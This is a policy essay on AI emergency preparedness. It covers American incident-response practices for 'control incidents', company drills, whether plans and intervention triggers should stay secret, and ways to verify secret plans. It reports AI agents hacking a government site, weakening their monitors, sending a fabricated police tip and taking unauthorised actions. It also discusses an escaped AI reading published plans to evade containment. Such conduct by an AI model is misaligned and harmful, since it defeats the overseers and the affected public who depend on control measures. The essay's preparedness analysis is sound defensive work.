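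In these statements, made from February to November 2026, British ministers described preparation in increasing detail. They neither said that there was a plan for a frontier AI emergency nor refused to say whether there was one. The September 2025 refusal to publish plans for catastrophic risks would cover an AI plan only if the government counted AI among those risks.

### The American practices for AI incidents

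In mid-September 2026, Sanger and Volz wrote in the *New York Times* article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that there had been "almost no substantive response" in Washington to the summer's incidents and warnings. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He did not say whether anyone had planned for it, and officials often plan for events that their leaders consider unlikely.

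A month later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. Three federal bodies published it: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The practices apply to existing systems as well as hypothetical ones that surpass humans at everything.

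The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing harm, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so their definition covers loss of control but leaves out most misuse.

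Much of the agencies' advice amounts to telling companies to write contingency plans. They advise companies to set out responses to defined scenarios, automate those responses where they can, and build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. They also advise companies to decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, run drills, and design security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit its weaknesses.

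National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later stages. During an incident, a company should:

1. Preserve the evidence, including the model itself and logs that the agent cannot alter.
2. Shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones.
3. Cancel any passwords or other credentials that the agents obtained, and remove hidden routes by which they could return.
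4. Rebuild the system from verified copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The company should also warn anyone whose systems the agents compromised. It should report to CISA and the police as the law already requires, then voluntarily send further details to NIST and the NSA. The agencies want to hear about near misses too.

None of the ten practices, as National Law Review describes them, covers what the government would do after a company reported an incident. Suppose a company tells NIST that its agents have copied themselves onto rented servers in three countries. The company can follow the advice on its own machines, but the practices do not assign anyone else to contact the foreign governments, persuade or compel the cloud companies to act, or decide what to tell the public.

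That is understandable in a document written for companies, and the agencies may still have procedures of their own. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security published a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which divides responsibility for serious cyberattacks among federal agencies. The plan might work for an AI agent that broke into computers. It would be less suited to an agent that did damage in other ways, such as the unauthorised financial transactions or movements of physical machinery that the three agencies also list as possible control incidents.

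On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 people discussed AI incidents, including misuse and malfunction. The bulletin said that the report covered gaps in preparedness and response, and that more work was needed to clarify who is responsible for what among the companies that develop AI models, the organisations that deploy them and their users. A government would find it difficult to complete an emergency plan before settling this, because it would not know whom to contact first.

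NIST's work on AI incidents follows a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre at NIST that helped write the practices receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press.

The White House has described one other form of preparation, a voluntary framework that can give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before their release, as reported in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Early access could help officials prepare defences against a particular model. The government later refused to release the framework's text to the Protect Democracy Project, but disclosed its title and length.

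### The annex to the 2024 memorandum

An earlier American document, President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, may contain something closer to a secret plan, though outsiders cannot tell. Most of the memorandum was public and told agencies how to use AI and test it for dangers. It also had a classified annex, which the published text said covered further sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

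The public has known that the annex exists, but not what it says, since the memorandum was published. The description suggests measures against hostile states, which might include some response to an AI-enabled attack. It does not mention loss of control. The classification does not show that the annex contains an emergency plan, since it could equally list intelligence priorities.

In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of the policies that followed from it. Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but it made the memorandum a poor guide to the current administration's intentions.

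### China and Australia

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, publicly names AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. It is a general plan for many kinds of emergency, more like Britain's Amber Book than a concept of operations for one risk, and it does not explain how officials would stop an AI system that had escaped control. Chinese standards officials have also published technical guidance for companies that provide generative AI services on how to respond to security incidents.

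Published emergency plans can be useful to people outside government. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event at least as destructive as a major natural disaster, measured by deaths, injuries or property damage. Such an event would probably kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. The paper notes that this threshold is consistent with the most severe level in China's natural disaster relief plan and with the definition of "catastrophic risk" in a Californian AI law.

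With such a threshold, a company can tell roughly which incidents a government would treat as national emergencies. The comparison with natural disasters comes from the paper, however, and Chinese officials may not have adopted the same threshold for AI. The American agencies have not settled on a threshold, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work.

Australia has already had the kind of incident such plans are meant for. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website and accessed private data. Narayan recounted the case in his October speech and said the government knew of no access to personal medical records and had found no evidence of a wider breach.

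Those statements concern the damage and do not show whether Australian officials followed a plan made for AI agents or the ordinary procedure for a hacked website. The ordinary procedure may have been enough, because a government can close a security hole without knowing whether a person or an agent found it. The government would also want to know whether the agent was still running or attacking other sites, and would depend on OpenAI for much of that information.

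### What the companies said

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of possible scenarios, and said it did not consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Both responses appear in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of the Axios report.

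OpenAI's reply was close to a bare acknowledgement. It confirmed the exercises, disclosed nothing about their content and tried to stop people from inferring that the company expected a disaster. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* still concluded that some AI leaders took the possibility seriously enough to want policymakers to be ready. That conclusion seems fair and is unlikely to have harmed OpenAI.

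Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders have only Axios's account, which relies largely on unnamed sources. A company may decline to comment because it runs no exercises, because it considers its exercises confidential, or because it does not want to appear in an article about catastrophe.

The OpenAI spokesperson who acknowledged the exercises also did not say whether they covered the technical response to an emergency or the political one. According to Axios, the companies' planning included testing worst-case scenarios but focused mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. An exercise about the reaction in Congress would do little to help engineers find and stop an escaped agent.

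Even so, OpenAI confirmed in a sentence that it rehearses for such events. When an MP asked about preparedness in March, Narayan did not confirm that the government does the same. The comparison makes the company look somewhat better than it should, because a minister's answer goes into the parliamentary record and other MPs can hold the government to it for years, whereas a company can stop its exercises without telling anyone.

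A company's exercises can cover only part of an emergency. OpenAI can practise shutting down its own computers, but it has no authority over a power station that its agents have disabled or over a rival's servers. In evidence to a committee of MPs in October, OpenAI wrote that "no company, industry, or government can meet this challenge alone" and that democratic governments must determine the rules. Anthropic also told the committee that governments must set the rules.

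## Who could misuse a published plan for an AI emergency?

Hostile states and criminal groups could misuse some parts of a published AI emergency plan, chiefly the exact triggers for action, the private contact details and the technical measures. They would gain much less from learning the legal powers and who is responsible for what, which the companies carrying out the plan need to know. So a government has a stronger case for withholding particular passages than for withholding the whole plan.

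### What each part would tell a reader

An AI emergency plan would probably have six parts: legal powers, decision-makers, triggers for action, contacts and communications, technical measures for containing a system, and prewritten public messages. The communications part would include ways to check that a message is genuine. Different readers would learn different things from the full text.

| Part of the plan | Hostile state | Criminal group | AI developer | AI system | Safe or useful to publish? |
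|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Little that the statutes do not already show | Little | What the government could order it to do | Little | Yes |
| Decision-makers | Whom to target or mislead | Whom to impersonate | Whose orders to obey | Who must approve a response | Offices, yes; personal details, no |
| Triggers | How to avoid a response, or provoke one | How far it can go before anyone intervenes | When to report and when to expect orders | Which conduct brings a response | Reporting thresholds, yes; exact thresholds for intervention, usually no |
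| Contacts and communications | Which channels to disrupt or overhear | How to pose as an official | Whom to call, and how to check a caller's identity | Which channels carry the response | A public address for reports, yes; private lines and identity checks, no |
| Technical measures | What the government can and cannot stop | Much the same | What it must be able to do on its own machines | What kind of response to expect | General duties, yes; methods, no |
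| Public messages | What people expect to hear | Wording to copy in a fraud | What to tell its customers | Wording to imitate | Advice to the public, yes |

These entries are inferences from what each reader could do with the information. To measure the harm, a researcher would need a published plan, an emergency, and a way to tell whether an attacker had used the plan.

A criminal group would normally want to avoid triggering an emergency response, but a hostile state might prefer to trigger one with a false alarm, because the government could disrupt its own hospitals and banks by responding. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of response to a loss of control. The mildest includes closer monitoring, while the most severe would itself do catastrophic damage and makes sense only to prevent something worse. A government has good reason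 to hide exactly what would lead it to use the most severe measures.

Prepared public messages are an exception, because publishing them can protect people. A criminal who copied an official warning could send millions of people to a fake website. If the government has already told the public where its warnings will appear and what it will never ask for in them, more people will recognise the fake. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a forum post by someone who worked for five years in humanitarian emergencies, lists who speaks to the public when false messages fill their feeds among the questions to settle beforehand.

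An AI developer needs the plan more than any other reader in the table, but it also has a motive to misuse it. If an intervention would delay a profitable product, the company might describe an incident as falling just below the threshold. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies resist precise triggers because vague ones leave managers more discretion and preserve the company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors. An inspector can at least check the company's description against a precise trigger.

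An AI system acting against its operators' wishes might also read a published plan and take it into account, as a human opponent would.

### When secrecy protects a plan

In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor, published *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, in which he tried to explain why computer specialists and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Many computer specialists say that hiding how a system works gives it no real security, while soldiers assume that an enemy will exploit whatever it learns. Swire argued that both can be right, because disclosure shows attackers how a defence works but also helps defenders repair weaknesses and coordinate. Whether to publish depends on which effect is larger.

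Secrecy protects a defence best against a first attack. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier who crosses it, but the next will walk round it. In Swire's model, the value of secrecy falls as attacks become more frequent, as attackers learn more from each attempt, and as they share more of what they learn. It falls more slowly if the defenders can change the defence between attacks. Thousands of strangers can test a website's login page every day and share what they learn, so the owner gains little by hiding how it works.

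An AI emergency plan shares features with both. Smaller incidents are already frequent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October 2026 four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, about half of which affected an outside party. Outsiders can watch how companies and agencies react to these incidents, and will learn the ordinary steps of a response even if nobody publishes them.

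A government might use the most drastic measures once or never, so an opponent would have no earlier response to study. Keeping those measures secret would remain mostly effective until the government used them.

Some information would greatly help both attackers and defenders. Swire's model also allows for this case, and the natural solution is to share the information with selected people instead of publishing it. Much of an AI emergency plan seems to fall into this category, since a cloud company cannot carry out a technical measure without knowing what it involves.

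In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it, so that only the key has to stay secret. Many people must know how a cipher works, and replacing it takes a long time, but two correspondents can quickly agree on a new key.

For an emergency plan, Kerckhoffs's principle means assuming that the text will leak and making the plan depend on as few secrets as possible, all of them easy to change. For example, National Law Review reports that the voluntary American practices for AI incidents advise companies to place "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its intended boundaries. The government could safely publish this technique because the secret is the decoys' positions, which each company chooses and can change.

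The principle has limits when a plan relies on people and places. The American government could not move the bunker under the Greenbrier hotel after a newspaper revealed it. It would also be unable to quickly replace the few engineers who understand a particular data centre.

In May 2026 CISA, the American cyber defence agency, learned that keys to some of its cloud systems were in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), replacing the keys took longer than the agency had expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of federal and industry partners. Officials who say they could change a detail of a plan after a leak should probably practise doing so.

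### Publishing the trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish one kind of trigger. Each has a safety policy that requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* compares such policies with China's emergency framework, which has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. It finds that the policies closely fit the first two phases, for which the Chinese authorities were still developing concrete mechanisms.

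Governments also publish some triggers. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) cover the criteria for when civilian agencies should respond to a cyber incident and the thresholds for reporting and for coordinating with others.

Publishing these triggers carries little risk, because a criminal gains hardly anything from knowing which capability would lead Anthropic to tighten its safeguards, or when one federal agency would call another. Knowing how large an attack would have to be before a government intervened would help a criminal more.

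Suppose a government will intervene once a criminal group's AI agents have taken over 1,200 computers. The group makes £100 from each computer, but only if the government doesn't intervene. If the government has published the trigger, the group takes 1,199 computers and makes £119,900. If the trigger is secret, and the group thinks it is equally likely to be any number up to 2,000, the group does best by taking 1,000. It then expects an even chance of success and an average gain of £50,000, less than half of what it would make if the trigger were published.

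Repetition would undo most of that benefit, as Swire's model suggests. If the group in this example takes 1,000 computers and gets away with it, it learns that 1,000 is safe, and it can do the same again and tell other groups. The government could restore the uncertainty by changing the trigger from time to time, provided that the companies and agencies could keep up with the changes.

A published trigger can also deter an attack. If the government announced that it would intervene at 50 computers, and criminals believed it, the most a group could make without provoking a response would be £4,900, which might not cover its costs. A low published trigger could therefore protect people better than a high secret one.

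Innocent events will set off a low trigger more often. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while a trigger set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Deterrence also requires that the government can do what it has announced. Criminals who doubted the threat would learn where the limit was but have no reason to respect it.

Gruetzemacher thinks preparation could deter even an AI system that was trying to escape human control, because credible containment measures would make it less certain of succeeding. This argument is theoretical and assumes that the system would weigh its chances in this way. It is also a reason to disclose that effective measures exist rather than how they work, since a detailed account would reduce the uncertainty that deters the system.

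A government could get some of both benefits by using two thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the United States might run a single government programme to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. She recommends that staff report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level at which the programme would have to pause. A national plan could use a similar buffer, in which the government would publish the lower threshold, at which companies must report an incident, and keep secret the higher one, at which it would intervene. Anyone who wanted to avoid triggering a report would have to stay far below the threshold for intervention.

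The case for secrecy also depends on whether there is an opponent. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial losses of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against people, from accidental ones. In an accidental case, several systems might react to each other too quickly for anyone to supervise them, and breaking the connection between them would end the trouble. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these cases and compares them to halts in stock market trading. Stock exchanges publish the price falls at which they halt trading, because traders need to know the rules and a falling market is not an opponent. A government could publish a trigger for an accidental failure for the same reasons, but nobody may know at first whether a failure is accidental or adversarial.

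A published trigger is useful only if readers agree on what it means. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. A ministry and a company could easily disagree about what counts as adequate.

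Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, reviewed many definitions of loss of control and found no consensus, even on whether people must be unable to regain control. They worry that without a usable definition, people will raise the alarm over events that don't qualify. Their lowest category, "deviation", covers events whose economic damage is too low for American agencies to treat them as national events. A monetary threshold would be easier to apply, although officials might not know the damage until days later.

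### Protecting the response while it is under way

An intruder who can read the defenders' messages does not need a copy of their plan. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that AI agents have already weakened the monitors watching them. He advises companies to keep their records where an agent cannot reach them and to check an agent's account of its own actions.

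Responders may also receive false messages. According to the same article, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Officials in an emergency would have minutes or hours to decide whether a warning was real. This risk is a strong reason to keep identity checks secret. The Department of Homeland Security gave a similar reason for withholding parts of its procedure for shutting down mobile networks.

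The American practices for AI incidents address part of the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to give agents access only to the information, systems and tools they need for their tasks, and to restrict communication between agents to approved channels. National Law Review adds that companies should prevent agents from reaching or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. A company that strictly limited access would also keep its agents out of the emails and calls where staff discuss how to contain them.

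But neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions specific advice on protecting those conversations, though both are summaries that leave out some details. The omission would matter most at a company whose staff use AI agents to sort their email or take notes in meetings.

Responders also need communication channels that still work when the usual ones fail. Denis Calderone, technology chief at the security company Suzu Labs, told Security Magazine that under recent crisis guidance, organisations should assume their phone networks and main channels may be disrupted. They should set up alternatives, such as radios, and test them beforehand. A government can give this advice to everyone without revealing which alternatives it uses.

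The American government runs an emergency channel on roughly these terms. The Critical Information Communications system, or CRITIC, dates from 1959 and carries urgent warnings about national security to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The public knows what the system is for and that its messages take precedence over others, but the most detailed public description dates from 1979. She suggests CRITIC as a model for urgent warnings about AI.

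### What companies and other governments need to know

Secrecy causes problems even if it works perfectly, because no single organisation can carry out the response. For example, a developer might plan to wait for instructions from the government. The government might expect the cloud company to act first because it owns the machines, while the cloud company has told its staff to do nothing until the developer confirms the problem. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but together they mean nobody acts. The three organisations can discover this only by comparing their plans before the emergency.

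Mengesha argues that existing company policies do not solve this problem because they focus on prevention and on what happens inside one company. He wants organisations to share their triggers and the reasoning that leads from a warning sign to an action. Otherwise, he writes, the most important conversations will take place for the first time during a crisis, or between people who don't know how the others are thinking.

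He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel chooses a set of emergency scenarios.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every scenario that concerns them. It states what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
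3. The authority compares the plans, looking for gaps and for work that two organisations both intend to do.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and revised plans.

The scenarios could be widely available, while only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans. That matches Swire's case of information that helps both sides. This arrangement would not stop companies from filing impressive plans they did not mean to follow, so Mengesha suggests that each company put up money it would lose if its trigger is met and it fails to act. The registry would be an attractive target, because a spy who broke into it could read everyone's plans at once.

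Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. Players who did not know the threshold for disaster contributed much less, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A game about climate is only indirect evidence about AI companies, but it gives some support for telling partners where the thresholds are, which a government can do without telling the public.

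Cybersecurity organisations already use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how widely information is shared. Each document has a label showing whom recipients may share it with. A red label restricts it to the people who received it, while "clear" allows anyone to share it. The American practices for AI incidents are labelled clear. A government could use the same label for the outline of its plan and a stricter one for the pages about contacts or technical measures.

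A government could also publish the division of responsibilities, as the United States does for cyberattacks in its National Cyber Incident Response Plan. A draft update, which CISA (2025) opened to public comment, also covers state and local governments, companies and civil society. The draft says it is not a step-by-step manual, because every incident is different, and encourages companies to build the framework into their own planning. An attacker would learn from it which agency investigates and which helps the victim, but little about how to defeat either.

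More people need to know than the developers and cloud companies. None of the outside organisations that TechRadar lists as affected by AI agents was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the main audience for the American practices. One was the Australian government, which OpenAI notified 84 days after the breach of the government's website. The article's author works for a company that sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps for customers to fill, but his point is hard to dispute. If an agreement between ministers and OpenAI is confidential, a hospital cannot use it to find out whom to call when an agent gets into its records.

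Hospitals, food distributors and power companies would also need to prepare for the response itself. Gruetzemacher points out that leaders will be more willing to order a severe measure if they know the country can withstand it. A government could therefore tell these organisations how long they might have to manage without a service, but not what would interrupt it.

Foreign governments are the hardest partners to plan with, because one of them may also be the hostile state in the table. Gruetzemacher writes that if an AI system has spread across borders, a government must either coordinate with the other countries or act on their territory without permission. Under older international arrangements, governments cooperate without exchanging full plans. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time. The International Atomic Energy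 Agency provides a common scale for the severity of nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue over terms during one. Two rival governments could agree on a contact point, a reporting deadline and a severity scale for AI incidents while keeping their technical measures secret.

Outsiders can also find gaps that officials have missed. When CISA's keys leaked in 2026, the researcher who found them sent nine emails and got no answer, and the agency learned of the problem only when a reporter asked about it. CISA later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". It also lost time because it had no plan for this kind of cloud incident and had to write one during the incident. Publishing a contact address earlier would have helped the researcher immediately.

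If CISA had published a list of its response plans, someone might have asked why it had none for the cloud. The list would also have shown attackers that gap. That risk would have lasted until CISA wrote the missing plan, which it managed to do during an incident.

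## How can a plan be checked if it is not published?

Outsiders can check much about a secret plan without reading it, but they usually have to rely on someone who has. Acknowledging that a plan exists does not show whether it is up to date, lawful or workable. Independent reviewers and realistic exercises can help with all three. Cryptography can show that the text has not changed since a certain date, which would matter to an inquiry after an emergency, but it does not show whether the plan is any good.

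### Publishing part of the plan

The simplest method is to divide the plan into public and confidential parts. Large American banks must give regulators a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. Each plan has a public section, which the regulators put online, and a confidential one. France publishes part of Vigipirate, its counter-terrorism plan, including the alert levels and advice to the public, and keeps the rest secret.

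Readers of the public part of a plan have to trust that the secret part, such as a classified annex, adds no powers beyond those published. A government could promise that it doesn't. The promise alone would not be proof, but a minister who knowingly made it falsely would be misleading Parliament, and an independent reader with access to the secret part could check it.

### Letting people read it under supervision

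The United States lets anyone read some sensitive accident scenarios under supervision. The Clean Air Act requires industrial sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes accident scenarios that estimate, for example, how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. In 2000 the requirement applied to more than 15,000 sites.

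The EPA planned to put the plans online because it expected public pressure to make companies reduce the danger. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a target. The EPA left the scenarios off its website, but people could still have requested them electronically under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress exempted the scenarios from that Act for at least a year. It told the president to spend that year assessing how much online publication would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents. The government then had to base its rules on both assessments.

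The EPA could not directly measure the benefits of publishing the scenarios, because they had never been public, so it looked at a public record of factories' toxic emissions. Journalists had used that record to name the "worst polluters", and those factories had since cut their emissions significantly more than others. Critics replied that economic incentives and other regulations explained most of the reductions, and that a hypothetical accident is not comparable to actual pollution. The EPA accepted that publicity was only one cause, but noted that even factories with fairly low emissions had cut them more after bad press.

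The Department of Justice (2000) assessed the terrorist risk and concluded that the distances and population figures would help someone choose a target. No terrorist had yet caused a chemical release in the United States, but the police had foiled two recent plots. One critic objected that, by the department's reasoning, baseball schedules and stadium capacities were dangerous too. The government answered that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, could itself become a weapon.

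Neither assessment estimated how many lives were at stake. The Department of Justice and EPA explained in their final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), that they did not have enough data. They restricted access anyway for two main reasons: a deliberate release would probably do much more harm than an accidental one, and publication would increase the danger immediately, whereas safety improvements would take time. The first reason leaves out likelihood, since accidents were already happening and successful attacks were not. But the agencies had at least written down both sides of the argument, so critics could find the weak points.

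The resulting rules were still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000). They require at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors who show photo identification and sign in can read the scenarios for up to ten sites a month, wherever the sites are. Those who prove where they live or work can also read the scenarios for every site that could affect their area. Visitors may take notes but not make copies. The agencies reasoned that handwritten notes would lack the authority of an official document and would take a long time to compile into a national database.

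Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. The EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* reports 227 visits to the 55 federal rooms in one three-year period, 76 in the next and 30 in the one after that, which included the Covid-19 pandemic. The state and local agencies that the EPA contacted had recorded no visits to theirs. Part of the reason may be that most federal rooms require an appointment, and visitors have to name the sites several days in advance so that staff can print the pages. The EPA also thought that a website run under the name "Right to Know" had made visits largely unnecessary, so the figures do not prove that people had lost interest.

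The government also offers an online tool that tells people whether an address might lie in the danger zone of at least one site. Residents can learn what probably matters most to them without seeing the scenarios. A government could similarly let a hospital ask whether an AI plan might disconnect a data centre it relies on, without showing it the full list of data centres. Officials would have to check who was asking, because an attacker could reconstruct the list by asking about every hospital in turn.

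A reading room lets people judge a document for themselves, provided the staff hand over the complete and current text. It suits thousands of similar documents better than a single national plan. The ten-site limit works because each visitor can see only a small fraction of the scenarios, whereas someone who read a national AI plan could memorise the trigger for intervention. A government would therefore have to choose who reads such a plan, as it does when it gives parliamentary committees confidential access.

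### Asking an independent reviewer

An auditor or inspector can read the whole plan and publish a judgement without publishing the text. American regulators do this for the banks' living wills. In April 2016 they announced that the plans of five of the eight largest banks were not credible, and published letters explaining what each bank had to fix. The public therefore knew that experts had read the confidential sections and were willing to reject them.

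A reviewer who approves almost everything provides little information. Suppose half of all plans are good. If a lenient reviewer approves 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, an approved plan has only a 54% chance of being good. If a stricter reviewer approves 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, that chance rises to 82%. Outsiders can estimate how strict a reviewer is only if the reviewer publishes rejections as well as approvals.

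People who cannot read a plan have to trust the competence, independence and access of whoever reviews it. Goitein argues that legislators have less incentive to oversee secret law rigorously when voters are not watching, and that judges who hear only from the government are less likely to reach the right result. An auditor who hears only from the department that wrote a plan has the same problem. The auditor could reduce it by also interviewing the companies that would carry out the plan, and by stating publicly which documents the department refused to provide. One expert is unlikely to be qualified to judge the whole plan, since it may take a lawyer to check whether ministers have the powers the plan relies on and an engineer to check whether a cloud company could shut down the right machines in time.

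Even a competent review can only predict how useful a plan will be. When Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's largest banks, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

### Rehearsing the plan and publishing the results

An exercise shows whether people can carry out a plan, which a reviewer can only estimate from reading it. A government can publish the date, the types of organisation that took part, the general scenario and the lessons, while keeping the plan secret. If it reports each year how many of those lessons it has acted on, outsiders can tell whether the plan is improving.

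Outsiders have to trust the organisers not to make the exercise too easy. Officials who know the date can reread the plan the night before, and a scenario may leave out the hardest part of the problem, as Exercise Cygnus did with contact tracing. If the imaginary system in an AI exercise never tried to read the responders' messages, the responders would learn little about dealing with one that did. An independent reviewer could choose the scenario and give participants only a day's notice.

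Some lessons are dangerous to publish straight away. If officials found that nobody at a cloud company answered the emergency phone at night, an attacker could exploit this until the company fixed it. The government could count the problem among the unfinished lessons and describe it once it was fixed.

### Setting a date to reconsider the secrecy

Secrecy often lasts longer than the reasons for it because nobody has to reconsider it. American judges seal many surveillance orders temporarily so that suspects do not find out about them. Judge Stephen Smith, who handled such orders, observed that courts forget many of them and the temporary seals become permanent. To get a copy, a member of the public would have to discover that the order existed, confirm that the seal had expired and ask for it. Goitein found that at least 74 legal opinions, memos and letters on national security issued by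 the Justice Department between 2002 and 2009 were still entirely classified in 2016. Her proposed reforms include time limits.

The chemical scenarios show why a deadline matters. Because the 1999 law set a one-year limit, the government had to assess both the risks and the benefits of disclosure. The rules that followed set no date for repeating the assessment, and they have been in force for 26 years. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind most of the public-information requirements it had added in 2024 and to offer limited data online instead, citing site security (EPA's *Fact Sheet*). In July its public data tool was offline while the agency considered the changes, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors environmental data, still cited the April 2000 assessment of terrorist risk in its comments on the proposal.

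A review date is most useful if missing it has a consequence. A government could commit to publishing an outline of its AI plan after a year unless a minister renewed the secrecy and gave reasons. This rule should not cover the plan's technical measures, because a clerical oversight could then release them. The public would still have to trust the minister to reconsider the secrecy each year rather than renew it automatically. Automatic renewal would be harder if the independent reviewer had to comment on each decision.

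### Proving later what the plan said

After an emergency, officials might be tempted to improve the plan before showing it to an inquiry. A government can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment before the emergency, which fixes the plan's contents without revealing them. The commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash.

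Suppose a government finishes an AI emergency plan in March 2027. It could proceed as follows:

1. Officials save the final text as a file, and a computer generates a random number 256 binary digits long.
2. They join the random number to the text and run SHA-256 on the two together.
3. They publish the 64 characters in places they cannot later alter, such as several newspapers, and store the plan and the random number securely.
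4. In 2032, after an emergency, they release both the plan and the number. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them and compare the result with the newspapers of 2027.

The random number prevents guessing. A spy might know every word of the plan except the trigger for intervention, a whole number of computers up to 2,000. If officials had hashed the text alone, the spy could hash all 2,000 possible versions in less than a second and see which one matched. With the random number included, the spy would also have to guess that number, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values.

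The hash function prevents officials from swapping in a better plan later, because they would need to have found two different files with the same hash. The best known general method takes about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly 11 trillion years.

If the hashes match in 2032, the public knows that this exact text existed in March 2027. The match doesn't show whether the plan was any good, because a bad plan can also be hashed. Until the government releases the text, the public can't tell from the hash whether there is a plan at all, because any text would produce a hash of 64 characters.

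Officials could also cheat by publishing hashes of several plans and later releasing whichever looked best. To prevent this, they should publish one hash at a time and state that it belongs to the plan in force. They could still refuse to release the text, or claim to have lost the random number, but everyone would know that something was missing. New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* describes a similar system for court orders, in which a refusal to release a document would also become known.

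Readers cannot check a redacted copy against a hash of the whole text, so officials should hash each chapter separately, with its own random number. They could then release the chapter on legal powers and keep the one on technical measures secret. A new hash might reveal that officials had just revised the plan, which could suggest that something had alarmed them. They can avoid this by publishing new hashes, made with new random numbers, every three months, whether or not the text has changed.

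*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a scheme that would let the public verify that secret records comply with secret laws, and would prevent officials from back-dating a record. It combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

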